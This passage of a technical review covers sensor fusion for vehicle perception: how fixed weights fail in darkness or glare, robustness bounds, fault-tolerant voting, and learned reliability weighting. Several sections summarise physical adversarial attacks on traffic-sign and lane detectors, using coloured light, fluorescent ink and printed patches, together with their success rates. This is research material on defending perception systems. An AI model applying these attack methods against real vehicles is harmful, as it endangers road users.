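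The weights don't have to be exactly right, so a rough adjustment for darkness would be enough here. With the thermal weight at 2.5, fusion beats the thermal camera alone for any positive camera weight below about 2.4, which is more than twice the best camera weight.

How much harm the old weights do also depends on how the camera fails. The thermal camera is unaffected in every row of this table, with an error rate of 10.6% on its own:

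| State of the camera | Errors, camera alone | Errors, both with daylight weights | Errors, both with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Lost contrast | 30.9% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| Added noise | 30.9% | 24.6% | 8.9% |
| Saturated, with a constant reading of −2 | 50% | 48.7% | 10.6% |

Multiplying every lost-contrast reading by four produces the added-noise case. This doesn't change the camera's own error rate, but it raises the fused classifier's from 13.9% to 24.6%, because the old weight of 4 now multiplies four times as much noise. A camera that automatically brightens its night pictures could raise the error rate of a fusion system with fixed weights in the same way.

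The last row covers the case where a blank white patch gives the same camera reading as an average bin. The camera then contributes 4 × (−2) = −8 to every sum, and the thermal reading must exceed 3.2 to outweigh it. About 97% of pedestrians have a lower thermal reading than that, so the classifier labels them as bins. The camera reading contains no noise, so checking whether it is steady would not reveal the fault.

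Movellan and Mineiro (1998), in *Robust Sensor Fusion*, use the term "catastrophic fusion" for a fused system doing clearly worse than one of its parts. They were interested in recognising speech from sound and lip movements, and first studied the problem in a simulation with two classes and two channels, labelled audio and video. They kept the weights fixed and shifted the video readings in random directions by increasing amounts. When the shift was large enough, the fused rule did worse than the audio channel alone.

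The fixed rule compares the squared distances from a reading to the two class averages. The difference between them keeps growing as the reading moves away from both averages, so the camera gains influence as its fault gets worse. In the daylight example, a camera reading of 10 is implausible for a pedestrian and even more implausible for a bin, yet it contributes 4 × 10 = 40 to the sum, while an average pedestrian's thermal reading contributes 3.1.

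Movellan and Mineiro's remedy uses the reading itself to estimate the noise level separately for each candidate class. A reading far from both averages implies heavy noise whichever class is true, so it has little influence. For a single measurement x in the daylight example, the camera's contribution becomes the logarithm of |x + 2|/|x − 2|, which is 0.41 at x = 10 and 0.04 at x = 100. In the simulation with 100 measurements per channel, the new rule never did worse than the audio channel alone. With two measurements it was less reliable, but still clearly more robust than the fixed rule.

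This works for readings that look unlike any class, but it cannot help with the saturated patch that reads −2. That reading fits a bin perfectly, so the rule would estimate that there was hardly any noise. An attacker would presumably aim for readings like this.

### Evidence from trained networks

Some trained deep networks also lose accuracy from an extra input, even though they are very different from linear examples with known noise. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on text and images together, then removed the images at test time. In 26 of 27 combinations of network design and dataset, the network with both inputs scored highest, a network trained on text alone came second, and the two-input network without its images came last.

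Removing the images lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by an average of 4.74 points, with drops ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. Part of any such drop comes from the lost information. But without images, the two-input networks scored below the text-only networks, and lost information cannot explain that gap because neither had images. Networks that mixed text and image features more closely generally lost more.

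Sui and colleagues also compared the directions in the data to which corresponding layers of the two kinds of network respond most strongly. The further apart these directions were, the larger the drop, with a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for differences between families of networks. The correlation could have other causes, but when they edited one layer of a trained two-input network to bring it closer to the text-only version, its performance without images improved, which makes a causal link more plausible.

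A dark camera image still supplies features that could lead the network to the wrong class, whereas for a missing image the network may receive zeros or a placeholder.

An input can also lower accuracy when no sensor has failed. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) tested fault diagnosis in heavy-vehicle engines, with five possible answers. A network that used text was right 65.3% of the time, and adding sensor data lowered this to 64.4%, a small drop that may be partly chance. Models that used only the sensor data scored 45 to 47%, against 20% for guessing, so the data did carry useful information. With fault codes as a third input, accuracy rose to 67.2%.

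*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) supports the same point with a controlled comparison of many fusion methods, none of which reliably beat the best single-input classifier. The two most promising methods had estimated probabilities of about 72% and 67% of beating it, while several others each had an estimated probability above 80% of doing worse.

One explanation lies in training. *Partitioner Guided Modal Learning Framework* (2025) summarises earlier work on late-fusion networks, in which the inputs compete during training and the network learns to use only some of them. If daylight camera images are enough to classify most training examples, training does little to make the network learn from the thermal images. At night it then has poor thermal features as well as the wrong weights. None of these experiments used a camera in poor light, so they make the danger credible but don't show how large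 it is on a road.

### How far a sensor must be shifted

The same weights determine how hard a decision is to overturn. An average pedestrian in the dark gives a camera reading of 0.5 and a thermal reading of 1.25. With the best weights, the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 2.5 × 1.25 = 3.625. Because the camera's weight is 1, an attacker who can alter only the camera reading has to shift it by 3.6 to bring the sum down to 0. With the camera alone, a shift of 0.5 was enough. With daylight weights, the sum is 5.125, but the camera's weight is 4, so a shift of 1.3 overturns the decision.

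| Classifier in the dark | Errors with no attack | Camera shift needed | Thermal shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 30.9% | 0.5 | – |
| Thermal camera alone | 10.6% | – | 1.25 |
| Both, best weights (1 and 2.5) | 8.9% | 3.6 | 1.45 |
| Both, daylight weights (4 and 2.5) | 13.9% | 1.3 | 2.05 |
| Both, equal weights | 10.8% | 1.75 | 1.75 |

With the best weights, the decision depends mainly on the thermal camera. A thermal shift of 1.45 overturns it, only slightly more than the 1.25 needed if the car had no ordinary camera. An attacker therefore gains little by targeting the ordinary camera, but the thermal camera is about as vulnerable as it was without fusion.

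Equal weights raise the smallest shift that works on either sensor to 1.75, the highest value any pair of weights can reach in this example. But they also raise the error rate without an attack to 10.8%, about the same as for the thermal camera alone. The weights that best resist an attack on one sensor therefore differ from those that give the fewest ordinary errors, and a designer has to decide which matters more.

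An attacker who alters both readings gains little if the limit is on the total length of the change. Lowering the camera reading by 0.5 and the thermal reading by 1.25 takes the sum to 0. The length of this combined change is √(0.5² + 1.25²) = 1.35, compared with 1.45 for changing the thermal reading alone. If the limit applies to each sensor separately, the attacker gains more, because shifting both readings by 1.04 is enough.

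Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, proved a version of this for networks that extract features from each input and then combine them linearly. If an attacker alters only input 1,

smallest successful change ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the margins that each input's features provide, c₁ and c₂ are the weights on those margins, and β is a constant. The term τ₁ limits how much the first margin can change per unit of change in the raw input. In the pedestrian example, β is 0 and τ is 1 for both sensors, and the bound gives exactly the shifts in the table.

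The numerator is the same whichever input the attacker chooses, so the bound is lowest for the input with the largest c × τ. A sensor is a better target if it has a heavy weight or if the network reacts sharply to small changes in its data. If the thermal features moved only a fifth as much per unit of raw change as the camera features, the thermal bound would rise from 1.45 to 7.25, and the camera would become the weaker point despite its low weight. The physical difficulty of an attack also matters. A torch might be enough to shift a camera reading by one unit, while shifting a thermal reading by one unit may require heating or hiding something.

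Yang and colleagues tested their explanation on videos with sound. Attacks on the audio lowered accuracy more than attacks of the same size on the pictures, both after ordinary training and after three kinds of training meant to make the network robust. They argue that relying on one input does damage in two ways, because it increases that input's weight and because training then does little to enlarge the other input's margin. The results fit this argument, but the theorem gives only a lower bound on the change an attacker needs, and a low bound doesn't prove that a small attack exists.

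*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) disputes the general belief that more inputs make a system more robust. Its theorem states that, for at least one input, an attack on the sound or picture alone changes the fused network's answer. This rules out complete protection, but a fused network could still be much harder to attack than a network with one input.

### Private and shared information

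In the pedestrian example, both sensors measure the same thing, with different amounts of noise. Real sensors also record things that the others miss. Kim and Ghosh built a linear model with both kinds of information. The quantity to predict is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

The first sensor records z₁ and z₃, and the second records z₂ and z₃. For a camera and a LiDAR, z₁ might be colour, z₂ depth, and z₃ the evidence that an object is there. A fused model can take z₃ from either sensor or from both, with weight g₁ on the first sensor's copy and g₂ on the second's. Any split with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ predicts y perfectly when both sensors are clean, so accuracy on clean data gives no reason to prefer one split to another.

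The splits give different errors once a sensor becomes noisy. If noise of variance σ² disturbs each part of the first sensor's reading, the expected squared error is σ²(β₁² + g₁²). The same noise in the second sensor gives σ²(β₂² + g₂²). Kim and Ghosh's loss is the larger of the two, which is the error from the worst single-sensor fault.

Suppose the private weights β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the shared weight β₃ is 4 and σ² is 1:

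| Split of the shared weight | Error if sensor 1 is noisy | Error if sensor 2 is noisy | Worst single-sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 17 | 17 |

The lopsided model would appear very robust in a test that disturbed only the first sensor. A fused system reported to "tolerate camera noise" may therefore simply make little use of the camera.

The split can be lopsided but doesn't have to be. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution divides the shared weight equally, as does training with noise in all the sensors at once. But an equal split is best only when the private weights are equal. If β₂ is 3 instead of 1, an equal split gives errors of 5 and 13, while putting 3 of the shared weight on the first sensor and 1 on the second makes both errors 10. If the second sensor's private weight is large enough, the best split puts all the shared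 weight on the first sensor, because noise in the second already causes a large error.

All these splits are fixed in advance. If the system knew which sensor was noisy, it could take the whole shared part from the other one. In the case with private weights of 1, the error would then fall from 5 to 1, whichever sensor had failed. The remaining 1 comes from the noisy sensor's private information, which the other sensor lacks. As Kim and Ghosh point out, redundancy limits the damage here, although statisticians often remove redundant inputs from linear models.

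The analysis also covers an adversarial attack on a two-class classifier, in which the attacker may shift every part of one sensor's reading by up to ε. Attacking the first sensor can move the classifier's score by up to ε(|β₁| + |g₁|), where β₁ is that sensor's private weight and g₁ is its share of the shared weight. If each sensor has a private weight of 1 and the shared weight is 4, splitting the shared weight equally allows a movement of 3ε through either sensor. Putting it all on one sensor allows 5ε through that sensor and ε through the other.

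Kim and Ghosh conclude that when neither sensor's private information dominates, training against attacks on all sensors at once can also produce a classifier that resists attacks on one. This is not guaranteed. A joint attack moves the score by 6ε under both the equal and the lopsided split, so training against joint attacks doesn't favour the equal one. A loss based on the worst single sensor does favour it, and Kim and Ghosh also turned that loss into training algorithms for deep networks.

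### When two sensors disagree

So far the classifier has added the readings together. The sensors can instead vote, but the number of sensors strictly limits what voting can achieve. If the camera indicates a bin and the thermal camera indicates a pedestrian, the system can detect that at least one is wrong, but it cannot tell which from the two answers alone.

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) studies how industrial control systems can combine sensor readings when some are wrong. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's method returns the range from the lowest to the highest value that lies in at least n − f intervals.

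Suppose a camera system places an object 38 to 44 metres away, a LiDAR 40 to 42 metres and a radar 55 to 57 metres. If at most one is wrong, the true distance must lie in at least two of the intervals, so it is between 40 and 42 metres and the radar is wrong. Without the LiDAR, the two remaining intervals don't overlap, so the method can return only the full span from 38 to 57 metres. That span contains the true distance but is too wide to be much help in deciding when a car should brake.

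Outvoting f arbitrary faults takes at least 2f + 1 sensors, so three for one fault and five for two. Even with three, it may be impossible to tell which one is faulty. If the LiDAR gives 40 to 45 metres, the camera 44 to 52 and the radar 51 to 55, the LiDAR and the radar cannot both be right, but the camera's range overlaps both of theirs. Marzullo's method still returns a usable range of 44 to 52 metres.

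The number of sensors needed depends on how they fail. If a faulty sensor can return a uselessly wide interval and the system cannot recognise it as too wide, tolerating f faults takes 3f + 1 sensors, or four for a single fault. If the system can always detect a failure, f + 1 sensors are enough, or two for a single fault, because it can discard the failed ones and use the rest.

Software can often detect darkness and saturation by measuring a picture's average brightness or counting the pixels at their maximum value, and it can then lower the camera's weight. Settling a conflict between two sensors requires information beyond their two votes, and these measurements can provide it. A well-made attack leaves no such sign, so a two-sensor system that handles a dark camera well may still have no defence against an attack on the camera.

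*Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (2014) considers a decision between two states from m measurements, of which an attacker can alter n. If n is at least half of m, the detector with the lowest worst-case error relies only on prior knowledge. With two sensors, one of which the attacker can alter, that detector would always choose the more common class.

In the simplest case, both sensors are always right unless attacked. When the object is a pedestrian, the attacker makes one sensor report a bin, and when it is a bin, the attacker makes one report a pedestrian. The system always receives one vote for each class, so it cannot tell from the votes which object is present.

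That attacker knows the true state and every measurement, and can make changes of any size. The sensors still have some value against weaker attackers. In the fused classifier with the best weights, a thermal shift of less than 1.45 does not overturn an average decision. A designer who knows that the attacker cannot alter one of the sensors can also rely on that sensor.

The counting rules also assume that each sensor can do the task alone and that the sensors fail independently. Radar's resolution may be too coarse for a useful vote on an object's class. Three ordinary cameras facing the same low sun can all fail at once, and they would then outvote a working thermal camera.

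## Experiments on cameras alone in poor light

Experiments on camera-only systems measure how much accuracy drops in poor light, and a second sensor would have to make up that loss. They also test whether deliberate attacks succeed more often in the dark. Attacks that add light to a scene work better as daylight fades, while the success of printed patterns depends mainly on the camera's exposure.

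### Accuracy lost to noise and low contrast

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four image classifiers on progressively worse versions of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When the added noise had a standard deviation of 90, presumably on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

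Low contrast did much less harm. Dodge and Karam lowered it by blending each photograph with plain grey. At a tenth of full contrast, the 256 brightness values shrink to about 26, so the faintest differences disappear but most outlines survive, with no added noise to hide them. Night pictures have both low contrast and heavy noise, so this test probably understates the harm darkness does.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, with the ratio for clean images added for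 comparison. Shot noise is another name for photon noise.

| Images | ResNet-50's errors as a share of AlexNet's |
|---|---|
| Clean | 55% |
| Changed brightness | 57% |
| Fog | 66% |
| Changed contrast | 71% |
| Gaussian noise | 80% |
| Shot noise | 82% |

ResNet-50 kept nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet when the brightness changed, but lost more than half of it in noise. The ratios of the two networks' error rates only put limits on the rates themselves. AlexNet got 43.5% of clean images wrong and presumably did no better in Gaussian noise, so ResNet-50's average error rate in that noise was between 35% and 80%.

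Part of the drop in accuracy at low contrast may come from the file format, since ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that every network tested did better on low-contrast images when they were saved as lossless PNG files instead, probably because JPEG artefacts stand out more at low contrast. The format made hardly any difference for noisy images.

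These networks are old, and current ones may lose less accuracy. The finding that noise does more damage than low contrast is more likely to hold for current networks than the exact figures are, because noise hides information that a clean low-contrast image still contains.

Resistance to ordinary changes in brightness also doesn't protect a network against changes chosen to fool it. In *ALA*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) made a ResNet50 classifier mislabel photographs by altering only their lightness, which left colours and shapes almost unchanged. In their first version, lighter pixels always stayed lighter than darker ones, as they do when a camera changes its exposure. That version succeeded about 10% less often than comparable attacks, so they dropped this restriction to improve it. They edited image files with full knowledge of the network, so their result doesn't show that natural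 changes in light would have the same effect.

### Attacks that add light

In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on a real stop sign at about 2 p.m., 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. They attached a patterned patch designed to be harmless until coloured light fell on it. One colour was meant to make an object detector misread the sign, and another to make it miss the sign. The combined score counts only cases where both attacks worked and the detector read the sign correctly with the light off.

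| Result | Day | Twilight | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the attack light off | 97.4% | 83.8% | 7.0% |
| Misread with the light on | 1.2% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Missed with the light on | 20.3% | 96.7% | 73.1% |
| Combined score | 0.1% | 48.7% | 3.6% |

The attack was far more effective at twilight than by day. At night, the detector was right only 7.0% of the time even with the attack light off. Jiang and colleagues attribute the night results to the patch's poor visibility. The experiment had no unpatched sign for comparison, so how much of this failure came from darkness alone is unknown.

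The 73.1% for missed signs at night is therefore hard to interpret, because it may include signs that the detector would have missed anyway. The combined score avoids this problem. Dividing it by the share of signs read correctly with the light off gives the attack's success rate on readable signs, which was 0.1% by day, 58% at twilight and 51% at night. By this measure the attack worked about equally well at twilight and at night, although the night figure is based on few readable cases.

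Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, measured the ambient light directly in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. They marked traffic signs with fluorescent ink that is nearly invisible until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. A Tesla's dashcam filmed the signs on a closed road, and separate recognition models then processed the videos on a computer, so the results don't describe the Tesla's own software.

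| Ambient light | YOLOv3 reports a sign that isn't there | YOLOv3 misses a real sign | ResNet50 misreads a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3% | 91.6% | 100% |
| 500 lux | 98.7% | 83.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.2% | 69.2% | 94.3% |
| 2,000 lux | 94.1% | 53.8% | 90.6% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.6% | 31.5% | 84.1% |

Ambient light had the largest effect on attempts to hide a real sign. Yuan and colleagues suggest that marks on a blank sign easily mislead a detector, but that it is more resilient when a real sign is present. The other two attacks still worked most of the time at 3,000 lux, so daylight offers only partial protection.

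The lowest light level in these tests was well above darkness. Yuan and colleagues call 200 lux low light, whereas *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) equates 15 lux with sunrise or sunset. Yuan and colleagues claim success rates above 80% at night, but they did not test at night-time light levels. Success might fall again in darkness, as the combined score did in the stop-sign test.

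Daylight weakens these attacks by reducing the contrast they create. Suppose an attack adds 200 units of light to part of a surface. If ambient light supplies 200 units everywhere, the lit part has a brightness of 400 and the rest 200. The contrast, calculated as before, is 200/600, or 33%. If ambient light supplies 3,000 units, the contrast falls to 200/6,200, or 3.2%.

Strengthening the attack light has a similar effect. In a separate test of lamp power by Yuan and colleagues, the least vulnerable model misread signs 77% of the time with the weakest lamp, and every model misread them more than 97% of the time with the strongest. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, raising the coloured light from a quarter of its full strength to its maximum increased the combined score on YOLOv3 from 0.3% to 84.7%. Much of the rise in attack success at dusk may therefore occur because the attack light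 is stronger relative to the surrounding light. The classifier may also lose margin in weak light, as the theory predicts, but these experiments don't isolate that effect.

### Printed patterns and exposure

A printed pattern only reflects light, so its contrast stays the same as the light fades. If its pale parts reflect 80% of the light that falls on them and its dark parts 20%, the pale parts are four times as bright as the dark ones at both noon and dusk, and the contrast stays at 60%. The pattern reaches the classifier intact as long as the camera records both brightnesses accurately.

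Overexposure reduces the contrast between the pale and dark parts of a pattern. If the two parts measure 200 and 50 on the 8-bit scale, doubling the light should give 400 and 100, but the pale part stops at 255 and the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) falls from 60% to 44%. With six times the original light, both parts reach 255 and the pattern vanishes.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a printed pattern meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting nearby objects. Their indoor scene included a bottle, a cup, a plant and a tennis racket. They varied the room's light from 4 to 61 lux and fixed the exposure time so that the camera could not compensate. Once the image became bright enough to clip, the detector scored as well as it did without the pattern. When they inserted the pattern digitally and changed the brightness in software, the pattern kept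 working over the whole range.

Dimming the room made little difference to the printed pattern's effect on the detector. Schack and colleagues also say that underexposure can weaken such attacks, but their brightness test gives little support for that. Underexposure may matter more in deeper darkness, where noise hides fine detail. When they blurred the images heavily in software, the pattern did not affect the detector, so it evidently needs a fairly detailed image to work.

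The pattern Sato and colleagues tested was much less sensitive to light. They printed a grey, dirty-looking patch for a 1:12 scale road and aimed it at lane-detection software, which finds lane markings rather than classifying objects. In all 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux, the software steered 20 to 24° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch.

The brightest condition in that experiment had about 80 times as much light as the darkest, while a 15-fold range was enough to make the indoor pattern fail. Exposure is the most likely reason for the difference. Sato and colleagues used a dashcam made for driver-assistance software, which presumably adjusted its exposure to the light, whereas Schack and colleagues deliberately prevented such adjustment. The colour of the light may also have contributed, since the indoor pattern was colourful and failed under blue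 to violet light, while the road patch was grey.

Poor light can help one attack and leave another unchanged. An attack that adds light gains contrast as daylight fades, because there is less daylight to wash it out. A printed pattern reflects the available light, so its contrast stays the same until the camera clips it or noise hides it. Too much light can also spoil a light-based attack. In the physical tests of SwitchPatch, the attempt to make a detector misread the sign failed when the coloured light was too strong, possibly because the light overexposed the patch.

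Clipping is still a poor defence because it could erase the lettering on a road sign along with an attacker's pattern. The objects in the indoor scene, by contrast, had large outlines that survived overexposure.

### Longer exposures and high dynamic range

A designer can try to improve the camera's picture before adding another sensor, for example by using a longer exposure. In the earlier example on a dark street, the difference between the coat and the wall was half the noise. Exposing for ten times as long gives 275 and 250 photons per pixel, and the difference rises to about 1.6 times the noise.

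Motion limits the gain from a longer exposure. Suppose one metre at the pedestrian's distance covers 50 pixels and the pedestrian crosses the road at 1.5 metres per second. An exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the outline over 0.75 pixels, and one of a tenth of a second smears it over 7.5. The longer exposure also clips street lamps, headlights and anything else already bright.

A network can learn to tolerate some blur. In *Generative Sensing*, Karam, Borkar and colleagues (2018) added small units to AlexNet to correct the internal features that blur damages most. They trained the units on blurred ImageNet photographs and tested the network on two other collections, one of scenes and one of faces.

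| Test | Original network | With correction units |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes, sharp | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| Scenes, heaviest blur | 29.1% | 82.0% |
| Scenes, average of seven levels | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Faces, sharp | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Faces, heaviest blur | 7.7% | 64.6% |
| Faces, average of seven levels | 40.4% | 82.4% |

The units recovered most of the accuracy for scenes, which came from only nine categories and could often be recognised by their broad layout. They recovered less for faces, where the network had to tell 130 people apart and heavy blur removes the small details that distinguish them. Even the face results may overstate how well the units work, because the collection has one frontal portrait of each person for each type of camera. The network was therefore apparently tested on blurred copies of portraits whose sharp versions it had trained on.

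Karam and colleagues used smooth, even blur without noise. A long exposure at night blurs the image in the direction of motion and leaves some noise, so the same correction would probably help less on a dark road.

High-dynamic-range cameras deal mainly with saturation. One common method combines a short exposure for the bright parts of the scene with a longer one for the dark parts. In the earlier glare example, an object at 1,100 units and its background at 1,050 were both recorded as 1,000, the pixels' limit. Halving the exposure gives 550 and 525, a difference of 25 units against noise of about 23.

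With high dynamic range, the difference between the two surfaces is 1.1 times the noise. This is an improvement, because they had been impossible to tell apart, but the difference is five times the noise in the same scene without glare. High dynamic range cannot remove the photon noise from stray light or supply light on an unlit road, so it suits tunnel exits and low sun better than darkness. If the camera takes its exposures one after another, a moving object may also appear in two places.

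### Enhancement and training

Brightening a dark picture amplifies the noise along with the signal. It hardly helped the detector in the indoor test by Shankar and colleagues. Denoising can help more, but it may reconstruct parts of the scene incorrectly.

Image processing has also done little against the physical attacks. Sato and colleagues tried five methods, including compression, blurring and added noise, against their road patch. The stronger settings reduced the attack's success but made the driving software fail on normal roads. The attack succeeded 99 to 100% of the time at settings where the software still drove correctly in every normal scenario.

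Yuan and colleagues got similar results when they tested five defences against fluorescent marks. No defence reduced the attack's success rate below 96.7% on any of eight models. Adversarial training was especially damaging to accuracy, which fell below 40% on all but one of the models, and the attack still worked more than 98% of the time.

Training on dark images can make a classifier more familiar with them, but slight exposure to noise isn't enough. Two of the four networks tested by Dodge and Karam had trained on images with small colour changes, and both still did badly in heavy noise. Training can also be too specific. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which a network trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle others, and training on several types slightly lowered its performance.

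Training cannot lower the Bayes error, so it makes sense to improve the exposure first. A designer could lengthen the exposure as far as motion allows, then train the classifier on the remaining blur and noise. When the car and the pedestrian are both moving, even the longest usable exposure may leave the image too dark to classify reliably.

### Separating weak light from a strong attack

Simulated lighting is a doubtful substitute for real lighting in these tests. Schack and colleagues lit their scene with a coloured lamp, then tried to reproduce the effect in software, using a small neural network to find the best settings. With the printed pattern present, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in simulation, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the attack's effect. The software had to change hue, brightness, contrast and saturation together, and the result still did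 not match the real image.

Jiang and colleagues' simulations also failed to predict how the strength of the light would affect their attacks. In simulation, attacks on traffic signs generally succeeded more often as the colour grew stronger, but in the physical tests, light that was too strong could make the attack fail. The physical tests are limited by their narrow choice of scenes: one indoor arrangement of objects, one model road, and a stop sign at three times of day.

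Outdoors, nightfall makes a light-based attack stronger relative to its surroundings and also makes the camera's picture noisier. An experimenter could separate these effects by dimming the attack light in step with the daylight, so that the attack keeps the same contrast on the sign. If the attack still succeeded more often at dusk, the noisier picture would be the likely cause. The experimenter would also need to film the sign without an attack at each light level, to check whether darkness alone makes the detector miss it.

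## How fusion networks learn to discount a failing sensor

A fusion network that gives its sensors the same weights at night as in daylight can make more errors than a classifier that uses only a thermal camera. To avoid this, it has to reduce the visible-light camera's influence in frames where that camera has failed. Training images don't normally come with labels for how much weight each sensor should get, so designers teach the network to do this indirectly. Some networks estimate each sensor's reliability and weight its features accordingly. Others train on artificial sensor failures, or correct damaged features before combining them.

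### One weight for each sensor

Mazhar, Babuška and Kober (2021), in *GEM*, built an early detector of this kind for an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Suppose a low sun whites out half of the ordinary camera's frame. Each image first passes through its own feature extractor. A small extra network then takes each sensor's features and outputs a number f, which GEM multiplies by the average activation of 16 of that sensor's feature maps:

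w = f × average activation

GEM scales all the sensor's features by w, averages the two scaled sets and passes the result to the layers that output boxes and classes.

Mazhar and colleagues include the average activation because they expect a failing sensor to leave the early layers of its network close to zero. This makes sense for a dark frame. If f is 0.8 for both sensors, and the average activation is 0.5 for the thermal camera and 0.05 for the camera with the dark frame, multiplying the two gives weights of 0.40 and 0.04. Glare is harder to discount this way because a white patch, despite containing few edges, has a sharp border, and some filters respond to brightness itself. The average activation might therefore stay at 0.4, and the small network would have to detect the glare and lower f to 0.1 to reach the same weight of 0.04.

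GEM is trained without labels for sensor reliability. Its small networks train with the rest of the detector on ordinary detection errors. During training, Mazhar and colleagues added random shadows and highlights to the colour images. When a highlight hides a car in the colour image, giving the camera less weight reduces the detection error, so the networks learn to do that.

They tested GEM on street scenes from California, with and without artificial shadows and highlights. The scores are mAP with a required overlap of 0.5:

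| Detector | Unaltered images | With shadows and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera alone | 39.5% | 37.6% |
| Both, plain average | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| Both, weighted average | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Plain averaging lost only 1.6 points, and weighting cut that loss to 0.1. The artificial lighting was probably too mild to show how well weighting would work in severe glare. A thermal-only detector's score fell from 65.5% on unaltered images to 31.6% with shadows and highlights. Changes to the colour images could not have affected this detector, which suggests that the experimenters altered the thermal images in that test.

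The paper also includes one real failure, an indoor frame in which sunlight saturated an infrared camera, but a single frame is only an illustration.

### A weight for each part of the picture

GEM gives each sensor a single weight, so it must weight the clean half of the glare-struck frame the same as the white half. Mazhar and colleagues also tried a separate weight for each position, but with averaged features this scored 74.6%, no better than plain averaging. Two designs from 2026 develop the idea further.

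Jahan, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection*, combine colour and thermal images to find drones. Their software warps the colour image to fit the thermal one, then weights each pixel of both images by how strongly a detection network responds there, with a built-in preference for the thermal image. It multiplies the colour weight by a reliability score, which is high where the two images have similar local brightness patterns and edges in the same direction. For example, a reliability score of 0.3 reduces a colour weight of 0.27 to about 0.08. The software scales the colour image's fine detail by this final weight and adds it to the thermal image.

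The reliability score is a fixed formula, with no training signal of its own, that measures agreement between the colour and thermal images. When glare wipes out part of the colour image, agreement falls and the formula correctly lowers the colour weight. But a failing thermal camera also reduces agreement, and the formula again lowers the colour weight, even though the colour image still works. Disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The formula also suppresses an object that appears only in the colour image, such as one that is as warm as its background.

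The test results fit this. On MS-COCO's stricter version of mAP, the fused detector scored 88.0%. Blurring and dimming the colour images lowered the score to 87.0%, while blurring the thermal images lowered it to 82.7%. A detector using only the thermal images scored 88.5%, so fusion did not improve on the better sensor in this dataset.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, teach reliability directly. Their system plans a car's path from a camera and a LiDAR in a driving simulator. During training, software damages clean camera images and LiDAR scans and records a mask M, which gives the damage at each point from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). Each sensor has its own network, which performs tasks such as marking the road surface and also outputs a variance V, an estimate of its uncertainty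 at each point. The network processes a clean and a damaged version of the same input, and the training target is

log V(damaged) = log V(clean) + αM

For most tasks α is 3, so the variance should be e³ (about 20) times its clean value at a destroyed point and about 4.5 times its clean value at a half-damaged point. The damage masks thus supply the reliability labels that GEM lacks.

In a second stage, the two sensor networks stay fixed and the fusion layers train on the difference between the planned path and an expert driver's path. The fusion stage multiplies the features in each image cell by exp(−ηV), where V is the cell's variance and η is a learned positive number. If η were 0.1, a clean cell with a variance of 1 would keep 90% of its strength, while a cell with a variance of 20 would keep 14%. A second factor divides influence between the two sensors according to the variance in their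 cleaner cells, while keeping each sensor's share between 15% and 85%. In the glare-struck frame, the cell-level factor would suppress the white half, but the camera would keep much of its share because the other half is still clean.

When about half of both sensors' data was damaged, the median error in the planned path was near 1.3 metres with both factors switched off, compared with about 0.4 metres with only the sensor-level factor on and about 0.3 metres with both on. However, Tao and colleagues switched the factors off in a network trained with them, so its later layers received features of a different size than in training. A network trained without the factors would probably have had an error below 1.3 metres.

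They also compared complete systems on simulated routes, using a driving score from 0 to 100 that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. With a damaged camera, their system scored 42.6 and TransFuser, an established fusion network without damage estimates, scored 32.1. With a damaged LiDAR, the scores were 44.9 and 36.4. The damaged-camera test didn't include a LiDAR-only system, so it's unclear whether fusion did better than ignoring the camera. A LiDAR-only system would, however, be unable to see the colour of a traffic light.

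### Training on failures

Sensor dropout changes the training data and doesn't require changes to the network's design. It blanks one sensor's input in a random share of the training examples but keeps the correct label. When the camera input is blank, the network can reduce its error only by using the other sensor's features. In a network that combines camera and thermal images, the thermal part then gets training that it might otherwise miss.

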